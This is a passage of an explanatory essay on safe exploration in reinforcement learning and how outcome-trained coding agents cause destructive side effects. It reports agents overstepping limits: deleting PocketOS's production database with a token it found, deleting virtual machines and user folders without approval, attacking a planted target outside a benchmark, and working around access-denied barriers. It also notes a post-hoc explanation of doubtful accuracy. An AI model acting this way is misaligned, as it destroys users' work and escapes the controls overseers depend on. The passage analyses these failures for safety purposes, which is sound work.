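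*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no resets. The agent considers only plans that are safe and return to a known safe set under every plausible model. Among these, it chooses one that would reach an uncertain state under at least one model. It then either reaches that state and learns about it, or ends up elsewhere and learns where its model was wrong. With high probability, the agent stays safe and becomes nearly optimal in finite time. However, it still can't find a safe policy if it could get there from its current policies only by going through unsafe ones.

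### When a model-free method is enough

Model-free learning is still a reasonable choice when failures do little harm or happen only in a simulator. Learning a second model inside the simulator would not make the real machine safer. Designers gain more by checking the simulator against reality and penalizing uncertainty, as SPiDR does. The penalty works with standard model-free algorithms.

Testing settings directly, without learning a model of the dynamics, can suit a real machine with only a few settings to adjust. The settings might be the three numbers of a PID controller, a common device that corrects a machine according to its present, past and changing error. Methods based on SafeOpt work this way, and As and colleagues report that these methods have needed remarkably few trials on real systems and stayed safe while learning. They don't scale to policies with many parameters, such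 as ActSafe's neural network with 750,000.

With larger policies, a model-free learner can still practise on a real machine if a shield or a person reliably stops dangerous actions. If no such protection is available and a failure would be serious, a model-based method is better, provided the designers have a safe starting policy and a justified limit on how abruptly the system can change. Without these, neither kind of learner should explore on the real machine.

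## What happens when language-model agents trained on outcomes act on real systems?

Language-model agents do most of their trial and error away from the systems they will later work on. A coding agent makes its early mistakes on copies of software projects, and only the finished model gets access to a company's files and databases. This protects the company during training, but it also means the model has practised where its mistakes did very little harm.

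### Learning from passed tests

A language model first learns to predict text, which teaches it a good deal about what commands do. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model works on a task, such as fixing a bug, for many steps and a program grades the final result. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex, a coding model from September 2025, this way on real coding tasks, and it learned to keep running tests until they passed.

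Developers don't always publish the exact update rule. A well-known one is group relative policy optimization, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Like REINFORCE, it is a policy gradient method, but it takes its baseline from other attempts at the same task. The model makes a group of attempts, attempt i earns a reward r_i, and its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

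In outline, the update is then

θ ← θ + α · average over the group of [A_i · ∇ log π(attempt i | task)]

The full version also limits how far one update can move the policy. When the only reward comes at the end, every step of an attempt gets the same advantage, including steps that had nothing to do with the success.

Suppose the task is to fix a bug on a machine whose disk is full. In attempt 1, the model clears its own temporary files and fixes the bug. In attempt 2, it deletes a folder of customer records to make room, then fixes the bug. Attempts 3 and 4 fail. The table compares a grader that checks only whether the tests pass with one that also gives 0 to any attempt that deletes the records.

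| Attempt | Reward, tests only | Advantage | Reward, records also checked | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clears its own files, tests pass | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2. Deletes customer records, tests pass | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3. Tests fail | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4. Tests fail | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training with the first grader reinforces the deletion as much as the careful clean-up, while training with the second makes the deletion less likely. A side effect therefore affects training only if someone thought of it and wrote a check for it.

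Even then, the check works only when the attempts get different scores. If all four delete the records, all four score 0, none is above or below average, and the model learns nothing from the group. If the model deletes records in one attempt in 1,000, about 99.6% of groups of four contain no deletion to penalize. The delivery robot has the same problem with rare crashes.

### Copies that can be thrown away

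Training normally takes place in sandboxes, isolated environments with their own files and programs. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy, which the training system deletes afterwards. The group rule depends on this reset, since the four attempts are comparable only if they begin from the same state. On a live system, attempt 2 would delete the real customer records and attempt 3 would start without them.

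OpenAI ran into the same difficulty when it wanted to test a new model on recorded work sessions. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, explains that such sessions are hard to replay because an agent's commands change things outside the model.

Resets may also affect what the model learns. Deleting an unfamiliar disk in a sandbox does no harm, because the sandbox is reset, and it may be the quickest way past an obstacle. Unless the grader checks for such deletions, training doesn't reward the model for distinguishing important disks from unimportant ones.

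Users can keep an agent in a sandbox after training too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company's Codex agents have no network access by default and can edit files only in the current project. Users can lift these limits, and for many jobs they have to, such as when an agent needs to reach a company's servers to manage them.

### When a sandbox leaks

A sandbox makes exploration harmless only if it contains the agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) refers to an incident earlier that year involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The incident centred on very hard problems from a security benchmark in which models practise breaking into test systems. It exposed weaknesses in both training and evaluation, so OpenAI placed strict controls on both. OpenAI later added stricter isolation and monitoring that can call in a person to stop a run,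 and it paused work that didn't yet comply.

OpenAI then tested whether its models would go outside an assigned problem when they couldn't solve it. The researchers took some of the hardest problems in the benchmark and planted an easier target in the system that ran the test. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of attempts.

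The incident shows that resets have a limit, since restoring a container does not undo damage to a machine outside it. It is weaker evidence about exploration, because an evaluation measures a model without updating it. Harm during an evaluation therefore does not occur as part of learning, even when the model, the task and the sandbox are the same as in training.

### Mistakes without learning

A model's weights usually stay fixed after release. The model still picks its words partly at random and may try a command to see what happens. Unlike exploration during training, this doesn't change the policy. If the command is a mistake, another copy of the model given the same task is as likely to make it as the first was.

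The harm therefore grows with use. If an agent destroys something important in one session out of 100,000, a million sessions will cause about ten such losses, and the next million another ten. A learner that drops an unsafe option after its first failure causes less harm. The agent's failure rate falls only when somebody retrains the model, gives it different instructions or restricts its access.

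### The PocketOS database

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026) that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, which hosted the data.

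*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) gives more of Crane's account. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the production data, and deleting it also removed its attached backups. Nobody had to confirm the request. PocketOS lost three months of reservations, and the disruption lasted about 30 hours. Railway then recovered the data from separate disaster backups, within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane.

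A staging environment is a company's equivalent of a training sandbox, and this one failed in the same way, because an action taken inside it had effects outside. Railway's chief executive said the agent had an access token with full permissions and used an old interface that lacked the company's usual delay before deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* (2026) adds that the agent had found the token on its own, and that PocketOS hadn't realised how much access the token gave. Railway has since added the delay to the old interface and to the deletion of backups.

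The recovery doesn't mean the agent's action was reversible. For exact restoration, Waghmare and Sufi require a full record of the earlier state and the ability to write it back without anyone else's help. A record existed, but only Railway could use it, and neither the agent nor PocketOS was counting on it at the time of the deletion.

### Was training the cause?

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause. The model wrote it afterwards, in reply to someone plainly unhappy with the agent, and a language model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its earlier choice. The Verge advised readers to be skeptical of such details.

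Training on outcomes could produce this behaviour. A model that is rewarded for finishing tasks and not penalized for side effects can learn to remove whatever is in its way. But a model without such training could also misjudge what a token gives access to, and so could a human engineer. One way to separate these explanations would be to give the same blocked task to two versions of a model, one trained with a penalty for side effects and one without, and count the deletions. The published accounts of the incident contain no such comparison. The evidence about the token and the missing delay is much stronger, because Railway confirmed both.

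Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed parts of its employees' coding sessions with the new model and with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and had a monitor rate each result from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Sol reached this level more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low.

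In one case, a user allowed Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so without asking, it shut down programs that were running on machines 5, 6 and 7 and removed working folders there instead. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.

OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and a tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence is partly responsible for the increase, and found that instructions stressing persistence can make the behaviour worse. This fits the idea that rewarding completed tasks encourages overreach, but the link to Sol's persistence is only suspected, and a different company made the model that deleted PocketOS's data.

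Codex also deleted files belonging to users outside OpenAI. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained the handful of reports in a July 2026 statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). In most cases, the user had given Codex full access, without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to point HOME, the setting that gives the location of a user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. The same mistake in a training sandbox would have no consequence except perhaps the loss of the reward for that attempt.

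According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, OpenAI told Codex not to reuse such settings, improved its checks on risky deletion commands and added reinforcement learning for safety. A developer can therefore learn from accidents in which users lose files, even though the released model doesn't, and the next version may be safer as a result.

### Training agents to leave other people's work alone

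OpenAI had already changed its training once because of destructive actions. It noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt them when a user edited files while the agent was working. So during the training of GPT-5.3-Codex, a second model played the user and made conflicting edits, and the agent earned reward if it didn't undo them. This made a previously ignored side effect count toward the reward. The developers could make this change only because they already knew which situation led to the destructive actions.

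To measure the effect, OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. According to a copy of the results on the website OwnYourAI, GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66 out of 1, and the next two versions scored 0.70 and 0.75. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) continues the series and adds a harder test, in which the agent must undo its own changes after a long session without altering the user's.

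| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Undoes its own changes perfectly | Preserves the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than its predecessor at what its new training rewarded, but worse at the related task of cleaning up. The versions may differ in other ways, so the new training may not be the reason. Either way, a model can learn to leave a user's edits alone in one situation and still destroy them in another. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 specifically to undo its own changes while protecting a simulated user's work. Both of its scores on the clean-up test rose, but it still undid its changes perfectly only about half the time.

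The score for avoiding destructive actions then fell from 0.88 for GPT-5.5 to 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI warns that figures for older models can vary between cards. If the score is the share of tasks without a destructive action, failures rose from 12% to 17%. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious but trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them, which may explain some of the difference. Both models scored 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly. These tests are deliberately difficult, so failure rates in ordinary use should be much lower.

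### Newer tests in simulated workplaces

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and project management. The instructions were ambiguous and many items looked alike, but every task could be done safely. OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval. The table shows how often the models caused some of the unintended outcomes.

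| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Astra was much safer than Sol without the policy, so most of its improvement must come from the model itself. For Sol, a written rule about when to ask was enough to eliminate destructive actions in these tests. The rule had no visible effect on service disruptions, which were already rare.

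By the rule of three, even a few hundred tests without a destructive action can't show that such actions are rare enough for a company that runs an agent thousands of times a day.

Another of the Astra tests comes closer to what happened at PocketOS. It starts just after the agent has met a barrier, such as an access-denied message, and measures whether the agent looks for a way around it. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol did so in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI switched off the outside controls that might have stopped the agent. The company built the test after Astra's training had finished, so practice on the same questions can't explain the improvement. Astra's rate is still high enough that it needs barriers it can't get around.

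When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra's flags included cases in which it used privileged access without clear approval. OpenAI notes that a test without failures doesn't establish that a model will respect every limit elsewhere.

### Predicting the consequences first

All of these measures train or restrict the agent's choice of action. Another proposal is to have a language model predict the results of actions before the agent takes one. The agent lists a few possible actions, the model describes the likely result of each, and the same model or another one scores the results. The agent then takes the action with the best score. This is model-based planning with a transition model that makes its predictions in ordinary language and comes mostly from the language model's training text. Such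 an agent may know that a deletion is dangerous before it has deleted anything, unlike a learner that starts from nothing.

In November 2024, Yu Gu and colleagues presented WebDreamer, a web agent that uses a language model to predict the results of possible clicks and judge them. It completed more tasks than an agent that only reacted to each page. It was competitive with tree search, which tries real actions and goes back if they don't help, and was four to five times more efficient. Gu and colleagues pointed out that going back is often impossible on real websites, where an action may place an order or send a message.

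A month earlier, Hyungjoo Chae and colleagues had started from a similar worry, that a web agent might buy the same non-refundable flight ticket several times. They found that the leading models of the time were poor at predicting how a web page would change, so they trained a separate model to predict only the important differences between one page and the next. Its predictions helped agents choose better actions. Both studies used models that are now two years old, and both measured completed tasks rather than how many accidents prediction prevents.

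OpenAI's replays are more recent evidence of how realistic such predictions can be. Because the company couldn't repeat old commands on live systems, it had a language model simulate the responses. The simulator had the original session, the exact state of the code, a database of earlier commands and responses, and read-only access to other sources. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to tell real sessions from simulated ones, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 42% of the time, where perfect imitation would give 50%. An agent about to act has less information than this simulator because it has no record of how the session turned out. A simulated response can also look realistic but get an important detail wrong.

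The PocketOS incident shows that the difficulty lies in predicting what an action will do. Suppose the agent had compared deleting the volume with asking Crane for the right credentials. If it predicted that the deletion would remove a staging volume and clear the error, the deletion might score 0.9 and the question 0.5, so the agent would delete the volume. If it predicted that the volume might also hold production data, the deletion might score 0.1. By its own account, the agent predicted that only staging would be affected. It lacked a fact about Railway's system that it could not have worked out from general knowledge. It could have looked up what the volume contained without changing anything, or asked somebody who knew.
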